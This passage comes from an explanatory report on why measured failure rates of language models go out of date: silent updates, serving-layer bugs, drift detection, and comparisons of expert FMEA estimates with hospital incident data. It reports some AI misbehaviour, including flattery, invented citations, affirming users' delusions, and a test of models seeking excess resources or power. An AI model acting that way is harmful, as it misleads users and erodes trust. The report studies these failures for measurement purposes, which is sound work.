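| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing names of software packages, preferring longer answers when grading |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring one's own output when grading, praising what the user already likes, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

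*AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the average time from publication to expiry as about 16 months. The shortest was about six weeks, for a tendency to reason at length about simple arithmetic. A stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

The average of 16 months covers only the findings that expired. The other 28 have lasted longer, and nobody knows yet by how much. According to the same report, about 60% of the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication, so the median finding lasts more than two years.

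The claim that flattery has grown also needs qualifying, because researchers use *sycophancy* for two habits that have changed in opposite directions. Models' praise now depends more on what the user says they like, but models give up correct answers less easily under pressure. A deployer therefore needs to know which habit a test measures. Queen and Zou classed six of their 11 findings on sycophancy and deception as expired. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the ordinary chat window, though one model behind an unchanged API address reversed its behaviour within two months.

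Widely cited findings are also unrepresentative. Papers become famous partly because they report large effects, and some of those effects were probably overestimates that would have shrunk in any repetition. Developers read these papers too, and may train models to handle their examples. A model that has learned how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry" may still miscount letters in another word.

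### When a failure becomes rarer but still matters

Queen and Zou's case study is about invented citations. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent any. Turner (2026), in a commentary also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, puts the best models' rate of invented citations at or close to zero.

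A failure can still be too common to ignore after a finding about it has "expired". A fifth of 55% is 11%, so a finding like this could expire while one citation in nine was still false. The verdict also describes a trend across 20 models, and an effect can remain strong in some of them. Someone who uses one of those models needs the failure rate for that model.

The total number of failures can rise while the rate falls. If a model's failure rate falls to a tenth while people use it 20 times as much, it produces twice as many failures. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that at least 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Many of the models in use that year were older than those Queen and Zou tested, so this figure does not contradict theirs.

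New papers also often describe old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published evaluations and found that the median model was 474 days (15.6 months) old when the results appeared. That is about as long as the expired findings lasted on average. Few researchers repeat their tests on later models. In a hand-picked collection of 40 evaluations, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found only three that had clearly done so, and only seven that had identified the tested version precisely.

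### How retraining changes rates that nobody meant to change

A model acquires most of its abilities in *pre-training*, when it learns from a very large collection of text. This is expensive, and developers do it rarely. They then fine-tune the model, which costs much less and strongly affects how it behaves. Narayanan and Kapoor explained the 2023 results by arguing that fine-tuning can change a model's default answer while leaving its underlying abilities much the same. As a simplified example, they suggested that one version might have seen more questions about primes during fine-tuning and another more about composites.

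A small change in a model's default answer can have a large effect on its failure rate. Suppose a model cannot tell whether a number is prime and gives "yes" a probability of 52%. At temperature zero, where it always picks the likelier answer, it answers "yes" every time. If fine-tuning for some other purpose lowers that probability to 48%, it answers "no" every time, and its failure rate on a test made only of primes goes from zero to 100%.

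Side effects like this are hard to prevent because a model uses the same parameters for every task. Training to improve one kind of answer can alter others, including kinds that no one tested. When a new generation also differs in pre-training data and size, researchers can rarely tell which difference changed a particular rate.

Developers can also reward the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the updated model praised almost any idea, including harmful ones. Gubailovsky recounts that the company admitted relying too much on users' immediate ratings. People tend to give good ratings to answers that please them, so training for higher ratings also trained the model to flatter.

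Reducing one kind of failure sometimes increases another. Developers who want fewer needless refusals make the model more willing to answer, and some of the extra answers will be harmful. Training a model to give fuller answers can also raise its failure rate per answer, because longer answers leave more room for error, as the study of legal research tools suggested.

The rest of the product can turn a harmless change in the model into a failure, as it did when GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code. It can also turn a change in formatting into a higher score. Chen and colleagues tested a question-answering program that required the model's replies in a particular format. In March, GPT-4 often did not follow the format, so the program discarded correct answers. The score on the same questions rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June.

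A deployer's own prompt may also favour the old version. Suppose the shop has spent months rewording its system prompt and brought the old version's failure rate down from 1.5% to 0.7%. Some of those instructions work around weaknesses that the new version doesn't have, and none address weaknesses that only the new version has. If the new version fails on 1% of messages with this prompt, 1% is the right figure for a shop that plans to switch models and change nothing else. A shop willing to rewrite the prompt should do so before comparing the two versions, using messages that aren't in the final test.

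## Changes behind an unchanged model name, and when to measure again

A shop that switches versions itself knows when the switch happens, but its failure rate can also change without the shop doing anything. Suppose the online shop measured a failure rate of 0.7% in March and has not changed its assistant since. By June, the model name in its software may refer to a new snapshot, or customers may be asking different questions. The provider may also have changed the *serving layer*, which is everything between the model's weights and the user, such as routing, filters, sampling code and hidden prompts. Any of these can change the failure rate and make the March figure out of date.

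### What a model name refers to

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, reviewed what nine companies that sell access to their own models publish about changes after release. All nine offer identifiers that contain a version or date. Five document an identifier that customers can pin, meaning it keeps referring to the same snapshot. Only two publish a list of the snapshots their aliases currently refer to. Some APIs return a dated identifier with each answer. The shop should log this identifier, though it has to trust the provider to report it correctly.

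The alias "deepseek-chat" has worked continuously since May 2024, but DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases under that name over 19 months, or about one every two months. A developer who measured a failure rate under that name and reused it a year later would have been describing a model several releases old.

Customers can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias. A name without a date used to be a sign of an alias, but Anthropic has used undated names for fixed snapshots since its Claude 4.6 generation. Abraham and Bucknall list "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an alias, although they also report that Anthropic's undated names from that generation are fixed. Customers can settle the question only by checking the provider's documentation.

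Chatbots are more opaque than APIs. Seven of the companies run both, and none of them discloses which snapshot answers in the chatbot. One person scored all the companies, and a second checked the evidence. The scores describe what companies publish, so a low score does not mean that a company changes its models more often.

### One ChatGPT-5 name, two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, provides the clearest measured case of a moving alias. It tested the model behind the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT is using at the time.

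Another language model played a user with manic or conspiratorial ideas and talked to the tested model for 20 turns. A grader then marked harmful behaviours, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help. The researchers ran 14 such conversations in early October 2025. They compared the results with those from SpiralBench, an existing benchmark that had used the same 14 opening messages to test a model under the same name in mid-August. A fixed snapshot of GPT-5 graded both sets.

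In August, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by about as much. Fourteen conversations is a small sample. The two runs were also separate projects, so a difference in procedure could in principle explain the reversal. But the same comparison for GPT-4o showed roughly equal results in both months, and a change in procedure would probably have shifted those too. The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction, because human graders scored the October conversations at 5.05 for helpful behaviours and 1.95 for harmful ones, a much smaller gap than the GPT-5 grader found.

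Kirgis and colleagues tested a model name that OpenAI openly describes as moving from one snapshot to another. Their result is a good reason to avoid such names when measuring a rate, but it is little evidence about snapshots that a provider promises to keep fixed. It therefore doesn't support their broader conclusion that safety testing is "practically for naught" because a company can deploy something different the next day.

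### When the snapshot stays the same

Pinning a snapshot fixes the weights, but the serving layer can still change and introduce errors after a request reaches the provider. In 2025, Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had degraded Claude Sonnet 4 while the API stayed the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recounts that routing errors affected up to 16% of requests and that another bug inserted stray characters into answers. Suppose the shop's assistant invents a refund rule in 0.7% of normal answers and 3% of misrouted ones. With 16% of requests misrouted, its failure rate is 0.84 × 0.7% + 0.16 × 3%, or about 1.1%.

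The serving layer also differs between companies that host the same model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts may also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save money, which can alter its answers. Of seven hosting companies, only Together AI stated the precision for each model.

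To measure how large such differences can be, Kirgis and colleagues ran the same 14 scenarios with GPT-4o in the ChatGPT window and through the API name that OpenAI provides for studying it. Human graders scored harmful behaviours at 7.4 per turn in the window and 12.7 through the API. GPT-4o also suggested seeking help about 40 times as often in the window as through the API. Hidden prompts, filters or routing could explain these results, but so could a difference in the models themselves, and outsiders can't tell which.

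*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) counts the serving date as part of the measured system, along with the model version and the way requests are made. Even a failure rate for a pinned snapshot should be reported with the date it was measured.

### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

An outsider can check for changes cheaply if the provider's API returns *log probabilities*. Before a language model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x", asked for a single token in reply, and recorded the log probabilities.

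These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because of how providers batch requests. The researchers therefore compare averages. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in one group of replies and bᵢ is its average in a later group, the test statistic is

S = (1/k) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|, summed over the k tokens seen.

For example, if three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first group and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3 in the second, the differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and S is 0.2. To test whether chance could explain an S of 0.2, the researchers shuffle all the replies into two new groups many times and count how often S is at least 0.2.

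In laboratory tests on five small open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that analyse the text of the answers.

The researchers then monitored 189 API endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for over four months. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four were on *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download.

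| Providers | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hosts of open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI, Azure and xAI | 37 | 11.3 | 3 | 0.3 |

Most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models, which partly explains the lopsided count, but these endpoints also changed at about four times the rate of the others. Published weights stay the same, but each host decides how to run them, so an endpoint's behavior can still change. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change.

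The 37 flagged changes are probably an undercount. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, so smaller changes went uncounted. However, no provider confirmed any of the 37. Of the four providers the researchers contacted, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

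### Why an alarm is not a failure rate

The shop's failure rate is an average over all the messages its customers send. Log-probability tracking measures the model's response to one input, the letter "x", which customers hardly ever send. It is sensitive because fine-tuning usually shifts the response to almost any input slightly. The size of that shift doesn't show whether refund answers have changed, or whether they are better or worse.

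Chauvin and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same but belonged to different tokens, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the provider converts text to tokens. Such a change might not affect failures.

The failure rate can also rise without triggering an alarm. A provider could change how long answers tend to be, or add a filter that rewrites finished answers, without changing the first token's probabilities. Customers can start asking harder questions. Many models can't be monitored this way, since only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

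### Silent updates inferred from small reruns

Some researchers have inferred a silent update when a repeated experiment gave different results. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge answers while a program gradually shifted towards the prompting strategies GPT-4o preferred, and measured how far preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Both sets of runs used the same dated snapshot, and Liu calls a silent update the only plausible explanation.

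A fault in the experiment is at least as plausible. The requests went through a proxy, a third company's server, which could have returned errors or a different model. The formula also gives exactly zero if the program never updates its preferences, for example because it can't read the judge's replies. When Liu repeated the test on 27 June through a different service, with a pinned GPT-4o snapshot, the effect returned at full strength. If OpenAI had changed the model, it would have had to undo the change within weeks. Liu reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between May and June, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show whether the model changed or the experiment was faulty.

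Chishti and colleagues make a similar inference from even less evidence. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, and they say this suggests a silent change in infrastructure. But their own repeated runs had shown that the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time. If each of their 25 prompts failed 10% of the time, about two would pass one day and fail the next without any update.

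### Comparing a model with itself

As when comparing two snapshots, the remedy is to test the unchanged model twice. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (October 2026) compared this to weighing the same object twice before trusting a scale. Kaplan put each question to each model twice and treated the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. Because the true difference is zero, any measured difference is noise.

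The main tests used 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would seek more resources or power than its task needed. Across 40 versions of two small open models, two sets of answers from the same version typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

Kaplan also found that readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about three points between server instances, which are separate launches of the same software and weights. Two runs in one session would not reveal this variation. The shop should therefore spread its repeat runs over several days and times of day, because its provider may send requests to different machines.

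A report of no change should include the smallest change the test could have found. Kaplan reports the *minimum detectable drift*, the change a test would detect 80% of the time, which equals 2.8 standard errors. It ranged from about 3 points, for a model that nearly always gave the good answer, to 23 points on a set of 35 harmful requests. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

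These limits are severe for rare failures. With 2,000 fresh messages each time and a starting rate of 0.7%, the shop has at least an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the new rate is about 1.6% or more. To detect a rise to 1.0% as reliably, it would need about 15,000 messages each time. The rate could therefore have doubled since March even if the shop finds no significant change.

### What to record with a rate

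Nobody can tell whether a rate still applies without knowing what it described. For the shop's March measurement, the record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact snapshot identifier, the company hosting it, and the numerical precision if the host states it |
| Date | 2–6 March 2026 |
| System prompt | Full text of version 14 |
| Tools | Help-page search, with a copy of the pages as they stood on 2 March |
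| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level, maximum length, filters |
| Inputs | 2,000 customer messages from February, drawn at random, one per conversation |
| Failure and unit | Written definition of an invented refund rule; rate per answer |
| Grader | Two trained members of staff, with their instructions |
| Result | 14 of 2,000, or 0.7%; 95% interval 0.42–1.17% |

If a language model does the grading, the record should also give its snapshot, prompt and measured error rates. The grader may also be called through an alias, and an update to it can change the reported failure rate even when the assistant stays the same.

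A rate measured at one reasoning level can be badly wrong at another, even with identical weights. The reasoning level is easy to overlook because many products let operators adjust it to save time or money. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to the questions about resources and power were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, it gave the good answer 30 percentage points less often.

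### A cheap alarm and a full measurement

Repeating the whole March test every day would be wasteful, mainly because people would have to read and grade so many answers. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running their check constantly and investigating more closely when it detects a change. At the average rate in their study, 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, the shop would get about one alarm a year.

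In April 2026, Chishti and colleagues proposed a procedure for the second stage. It specifies what to test and what to do with the result, but it does not include a lightweight check for signs that the model has changed.

1. Write a *production contract* that states what the product must do, with a measurable limit for each requirement.
2. Group the test inputs by type of risk, so that a good average can't hide a serious failure in one group.
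3. Run each input several times and record the model, date and prompt.
4. Compare each group with its limit at a *compatibility gate*. If a group fails, review the problem, change the prompt or switch to a fallback, and then test again.

In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, produce correctly formatted data every time, and never write code with a security flaw. They tried the approach by hand on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, and found formatting failures in some newer models that an overall score would have hidden.

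They admit that they set their limits by intuition, and a limit of zero is particularly hard to verify. By the rule of three, 25 different prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%. The shop could instead require the upper end of the confidence interval to stay below a tolerable rate, say 1.5%. The March result passes, because its interval ends at 1.17%. If a new test in June finds 26 failures in 2,000 answers, the estimated rate is 1.3% and the interval runs from 0.9% to 1.9%. The estimate is still below the limit, but the true rate may not be, so the shop should investigate.

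The gate can block an update only if the shop can stay on the old snapshot. When a provider changes the serving layer or moves an alias, customers are already getting the new behaviour by the time the alarm goes off. The shop then needs a fallback it has already tested, such as sending refund questions to staff.

A full re-measurement should use two sets of messages. Rerunning the March messages and making the paired comparison described earlier shows whether the assistant has changed. Fresh messages from June show how often it fails now. If the old messages still give 0.7% and the new ones give 1.3%, the most likely cause is a change in what customers ask, and going back to an older model wouldn't help.

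The shop also needs triggers for measuring again that don't depend on the model. Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log every change to prompts, filters, search systems, routing and tools, and the shop can do the same for its own product. It should also measure on a fixed schedule, perhaps every quarter, because customers' questions can drift unnoticed and OpenAI's production rates changed from week to week even within one deployment.

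### Official rules on reusing old evidence

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter was led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), lets developers rely on earlier evidence after a change for some models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The European Commission says that chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

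Signatories to the code normally have to bring in independent evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says they can skip this if they show that a model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the code, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. They show similarity through comparable benchmark results and shared characteristics such as architecture. Signatories also don't have to publish summaries of their safety reports for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

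The exemption concerns *systemic risks*, or large-scale harms, and its reasoning should not be extended to an ordinary failure rate. The rate of hateful content doubled from one GPT-5 model to the next, even though the two shared a developer and a product. The shop could not conclude from similar benchmark scores that a new model invents refund rules as rarely as the old one.

In the United States, by contrast, the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a plan for future changes with its application for approval, under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their possible effects. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. A change outside the plan, or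 one for which the manufacturer can't follow the agreed procedure, will normally need a new application, according to StarFish Medical, a device-design firm.

StarFish Medical describes the agency's example of software that monitors intensive-care patients for signs of deterioration. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model on new data to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity to real emergencies stays within a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest drop in sensitivity that the manufacturer and the agency have agreed to accept. If the margin is two percentage points, the manufacturer has to show that sensitivity has fallen by less than two points, and finding no significant difference in a small test is not enough.

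The European exemption lets evidence about one model stand in for evidence about another. The American plan reuses the approval but still requires new measurements of each updated device, which makes it the better example to follow for a failure rate. Before a new snapshot arrives, when nobody has a reason to loosen the limits, the shop could write down its test, its sample size and the largest increase in the failure rate it will accept. But unlike a device manufacturer, which decides when to update its own software, the shop rents its model and may have to run the agreed test on a change that its provider has already made.

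## Expert estimates compared with measured frequencies

Testing takes time and money, so the online shop might instead ask its support staff how often the assistant invents a refund rule. They read its answers every day, and asking them takes an afternoon. Hospitals have long relied on such estimates, and a few researchers have compared them with records of what went wrong. Similar comparisons are rarer for language models, and most of them are not about failure rates.

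### How a team turns its opinion into a score

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team draws a flowchart of a process, asks what could go wrong at each step, and scores each failure mode for occurrence, severity and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. A high detectability score means that the failure is hard to notice. The team multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number*, and usually deals with the highest numbers first. Aircraft and car makers use FMEA widely, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s.

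Each occurrence score represents a range of frequencies. On the scale in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the lowest score means a frequency below 0.01% and the highest means one above 5%. An invented refund rule that appears in 0.7% of answers would score about 7. If the shop rates its severity 5 and its detectability 9 because few customers check the policy, the risk priority number is 7 × 5 × 9 = 315.

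*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that multiplying the scores is mathematically unsound because they are only ranks. A failure that scores 8 for severity is worse than one that scores 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. A frequent nuisance (severity 3, occurrence 8, detectability 8) and a rare disaster (8, 3, 8) both have a product of 192. If the team raises each severity score by one point, the nuisance's product rises to 256 and the disaster's only to 216.

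Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, give an example from lung radiotherapy. Mispositioning a patient by up to 5 mm scored 4 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 7 for detectability, for a product of 252. Treating the wrong patient scored 10, 2 and 2, for a product of 40, which ranked it 31st of 36. They recommend writing the three scores side by side, with severity first, instead of multiplying them, so that treating the wrong patient ranks near the top.

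### Two hospital teams and 22 incidents

Shebl and colleagues studied two teams from large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. In 2009, each team carried out its own failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams had 14 members in total, including doctors, nurses and pharmacists. A researcher then followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks and found that the teams had described the main steps correctly.

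The researchers next compared the teams' lists with the trust's database of incident reports. Between January 2006 and January 2009, staff had filed 52 reports involving the two drugs, and 22 of these met the study's criteria. Thirteen of the 22 (59%) were of types that the teams had foreseen. The sample is small, so the Wilson interval for that share is wide, from 39% to 77%. Of the other nine incidents, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route of administration. Omitted doses were the most common type of incident in the database, but neither team had listed them.

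The teams' occurrence scores had little relation to how often staff reported each failure. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams thought one failure happened every three or four days, but it was rated "rare" in the database.

Shebl and colleagues also compared the teams' scores with the reporters' own ratings of how likely each incident was to recur. They report a rank correlation of 0.77, which is high but was not statistically significant. A correlation that high would have been significant with as few as eight pairs of ratings, so the lack of significance is due to too little data and can't show that the two sets of ratings were unrelated.

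Incident reports are a poor measure of how often failures happen, because staff report only a fraction of them. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which a reporting system caught about 6% of the harmful events found by a systematic review of patients' records, and another in which voluntary reports caught 1% of prescribing errors. If a failure happens once a month, as the teams believed, it happens 36 times in three years. The database would then contain about two reports of it if staff report 6% of cases, and probably none if they report 1%. A database with one or two reports is therefore consistent with the teams' estimate.

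However, underreporting can't explain why the teams overlooked omitted doses. Missing reports make a failure look rarer than it is, but a report of an unlisted failure still shows that the list was incomplete. The study is therefore better evidence about how complete the teams' lists were than about how accurate their frequency estimates were.

The teams' scores also gave frequency per unit of time rather than per dose. A failure that happens once a month affects one dose in 300 on a ward that gives ten doses a day, but would affect one answer in 1.5 million in the shop, which sends 50,000 answers a day. Comparing such a score with a measured failure rate therefore requires knowing how many chances to fail there were.

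Shebl and colleagues add that an FMEA's conclusions are usually "short lived", because hospitals change their guidelines, technology and staff. So an expert's estimate goes out of date for much the same reasons as a measured rate.

### What radiotherapy teams missed

Gilmore and Rowbottom's team at an English cancer centre had two oncologists, two physicists and three radiographers. One of the physicists drafted a list of 34 failure modes, and the members separately scored each one out of ten on three scales before meeting to agree on final scores. For half of the failure modes, the members' scores differed by more than five points on at least one scale.

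The researchers compared the finished list with the centre's incident reports from April 2017 to March 2019. In those two years the centre treated 750 lung patients with this kind of radiotherapy, and staff reported 38 incidents. The team had not anticipated 13 of them (34%). Six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were missed scans. The others were a technical fault and a failure to tell a patient about a change in treatment.

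Like the hospital teams, the people in this study thought of steps that staff might do wrongly but overlooked steps that staff might skip. A shop's team could easily make the same mistake. It would probably list invented refund rules, but might not list an answer that omits the deadline for returning an item, or a complaint that the assistant should have passed to a person.

In Gilmore and Rowbottom's tables, the five failure modes that staff reported most had three or four reports each, equal to 0.4% or 0.5% of patients. The team had given all five an occurrence score of 3 or 4, which means less than about 0.15%. If the scores refer to patients, the team underestimated these five by a factor of at least about three, and unreported cases would make the gap wider. Part of the gap comes from selecting the five with the most reports, which will tend to include any that happened unusually often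 by chance. Gilmore and Rowbottom suggest instead that the team's estimated frequencies were too high, since staff reported so few incidents.

The three failures that scored 8 or 9 for occurrence in the published rankings, including the small positioning error, are not among the five most reported. This doesn't prove that the team overestimated how often they occur, because few people report a positioning error of three millimetres.

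Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) tried to collect enough reports in a German radiotherapy department to check experts' ratings of how often failures occur. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, they describe a reporting page with a button for each of 23 failure modes from an earlier failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Staff submitted 304 reports over 15 months. The ratings were checked with a *sequential test*, which compares how probable the reports so far would be under the experts' rating and under the next rating up. The rating is changed once the evidence is strong enough.

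After the test, Kornek and colleagues raised one of the 23 ratings. Experts had thought that mistakes in outlining healthy organs happened several times a year, but staff reported 68 of them, or more than four a month. The other 22 ratings stayed the same, but this is weak evidence that they were accurate, because staff never reported 12 of the failure modes and reported most of the others only a few times. Kornek and colleagues never lowered a rating, because failures might have happened without being reported. They concluded that checking occurrence ratings against local incident reports was not feasible.

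The reports were much more useful for finding failures the experts had missed. The department used them to add 16 failure modes to its original 23. The unforeseen incidents in Gilmore and Rowbottom's study were mostly minor, but the 16 new failure modes in Germany had risk priority numbers similar to those of the original 23.

### Estimating occurrence from two successive checks

Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, found a way to estimate how many failures go unnoticed. It requires two people to check the same work in turn and record what they find. Let N be the unknown number of failures and c the chance that a check catches any one of them. The first check catches N₁ failures, and the second catches N₂ of those that remain:

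N₁ = N · c

N₂ = (N − N₁) · c.

Solving the two equations gives

c = 1 − N₂/N₁ and N = N₁² / (N₁ − N₂).

In one clinic, the first check of 2,358 treatment plans found eight dose calculation errors, and the second found two more. Each check therefore has an estimated 75% chance (1 − 2/8) of catching an error, and the estimated total number of errors is 8²/(8 − 2), or about 11. The checks caught ten of these, so about one got past both. The failure rate is roughly 0.5%, and each failure has about a 6% chance (0.25 × 0.25) of escaping both checks.

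A panel of experts from several institutions had estimated that the same failure occurred in about 0.15% of plans, with 2% going undetected. Both estimates were about a third of this clinic's figures. The difference in frequency is unlikely to be due to chance, because the Wilson interval for the ten errors the checks found is 0.23% to 0.78%. The panel may still have been right about clinics in general. An accurate estimate for the average clinic can still be a poor guide to one clinic, just as an average failure rate across many shops' assistants would be a poor guide to the rate for this shop's assistant.

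The definition of the failure matters as much here as it does when a grader counts answers. For errors in outlining organs, Kim and colleagues measured an occurrence score of 10, while the panel had estimated 6. The clinic had counted every error, including a missing slice of an organ far from the radiation beam, but the panel had been thinking of errors that could harm a patient.

The shop could use this method to estimate how many invented rules its reviewers miss. If one person reads 2,000 answers and finds 12, and a second person reads the rest and finds three, the formula gives a total of 16. It assumes that both readers are equally good and that every failure is equally easy to spot. If some invented rules look so plausible that both readers miss them, the estimate will be too low. The formula gives no usable answer if the second reader finds as many failures as the first.

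### FMEA for text written by a language model

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir et al., 2026) adapts a version of FMEA to hospital discharge summaries written by a language model. A panel of eight experts drew up 14 failure modes from published research and their own discussion. The adapted scheme rates occurrence, severity and detectability on five-point scales instead of ten-point ones. Reviewers applied it to 36 summaries that the open model GPT-OSS 120B had written from the records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals.

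The reviewers worked independently over two rounds and agreed more in the second. By then, they had moderate to substantial agreement about which failures a summary contained, and good agreement about how severe and detectable those failures were. This agreement is useful because a failure rate means little if reviewers can't agree on what to count.

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong about how often a model fails. Two doctors might both say that a model "rarely" gets a drug dose wrong, and both be wrong by a factor of ten. Even perfect agreement about every error in 36 summaries would show only that they apply the definitions in the same way, not how often the model will make those errors with other patients.

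Thirty-six summaries of four patients are also too few to measure most failure rates. If none of the summaries contained a certain error and the summaries were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 8%. But summaries of the same patient draw on the same records, so the cautious approach described earlier is to count patients instead. Four patients without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

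Even a small count can reveal a problem without an expert estimate. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* describes 25 summaries in German, a third of which gave the wrong age for the patient, which the model had calculated from the dates of birth and discharge. The Wilson interval for eight errors in 25 is wide, from 17% to 52%, but even the lower end is high enough that the hospital should calculate the age with ordinary software. Such counts are not routinely done in this field. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of published research, found that only six studies, or 20%, had analysed failures.

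The main practical argument for estimating occurrence by opinion is also weaker for language models. Shebl and colleagues note that collecting objective data on every possible failure in a hospital would be expensive and slow. Nobody can give a thousand patients an antibiotic just to see how often something goes wrong. But the shop can run its assistant on a thousand old messages in a few minutes, and most of the work is in grading the answers.

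### Forecasts of evaluation results

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposes testing how well people understand a model by having them predict its results. A developer receives the results of a first set of tests. A regulator then describes a second, more varied set, and the developer, who cannot run the model, predicts how it will do on them. If the developer's answers to yes-or-no questions are right only about half the time, the regulator might ask for more testing before release.

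Chan's proposal contains no results. It would also need a different scoring rule for rare failures, because someone who always predicts "no failure" would be right almost every time. A better test would have forecasters estimate the failure rate and would score each estimate by its multiplicative error.

Chan also distinguishes knowing what conditions a model will meet in the real world from knowing how it will behave in them. A forecaster needs both, and they correspond to the input distribution and the elicitation probabilities. The proposal tests only the second kind of knowledge, so a developer could do well and still misjudge the failure rate in a deployment whose users ask unexpected questions. Chan acknowledges that a developer who is unsure about a model might do better to run more tests.

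The Forecasting Research Institute has compared expert forecasts with a measured result, although the result was people's performance, not a model's failure rate. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The survey covered a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work over eight weeks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use mid-2025 language models. The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three main tasks.

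| | Internet only | Multiplicative error | Internet and language models | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 1.2 | 16% | 3.1 |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 1.8 | 27% | 5.2 |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 4.5 | 40% | 7.7 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | | 5.2% | |

(The forecasts are medians. *Superforecasters* are people with a record of accurate forecasts. The other 30 forecasters were experts in biosecurity, whose medians lay between those of the two groups shown.)

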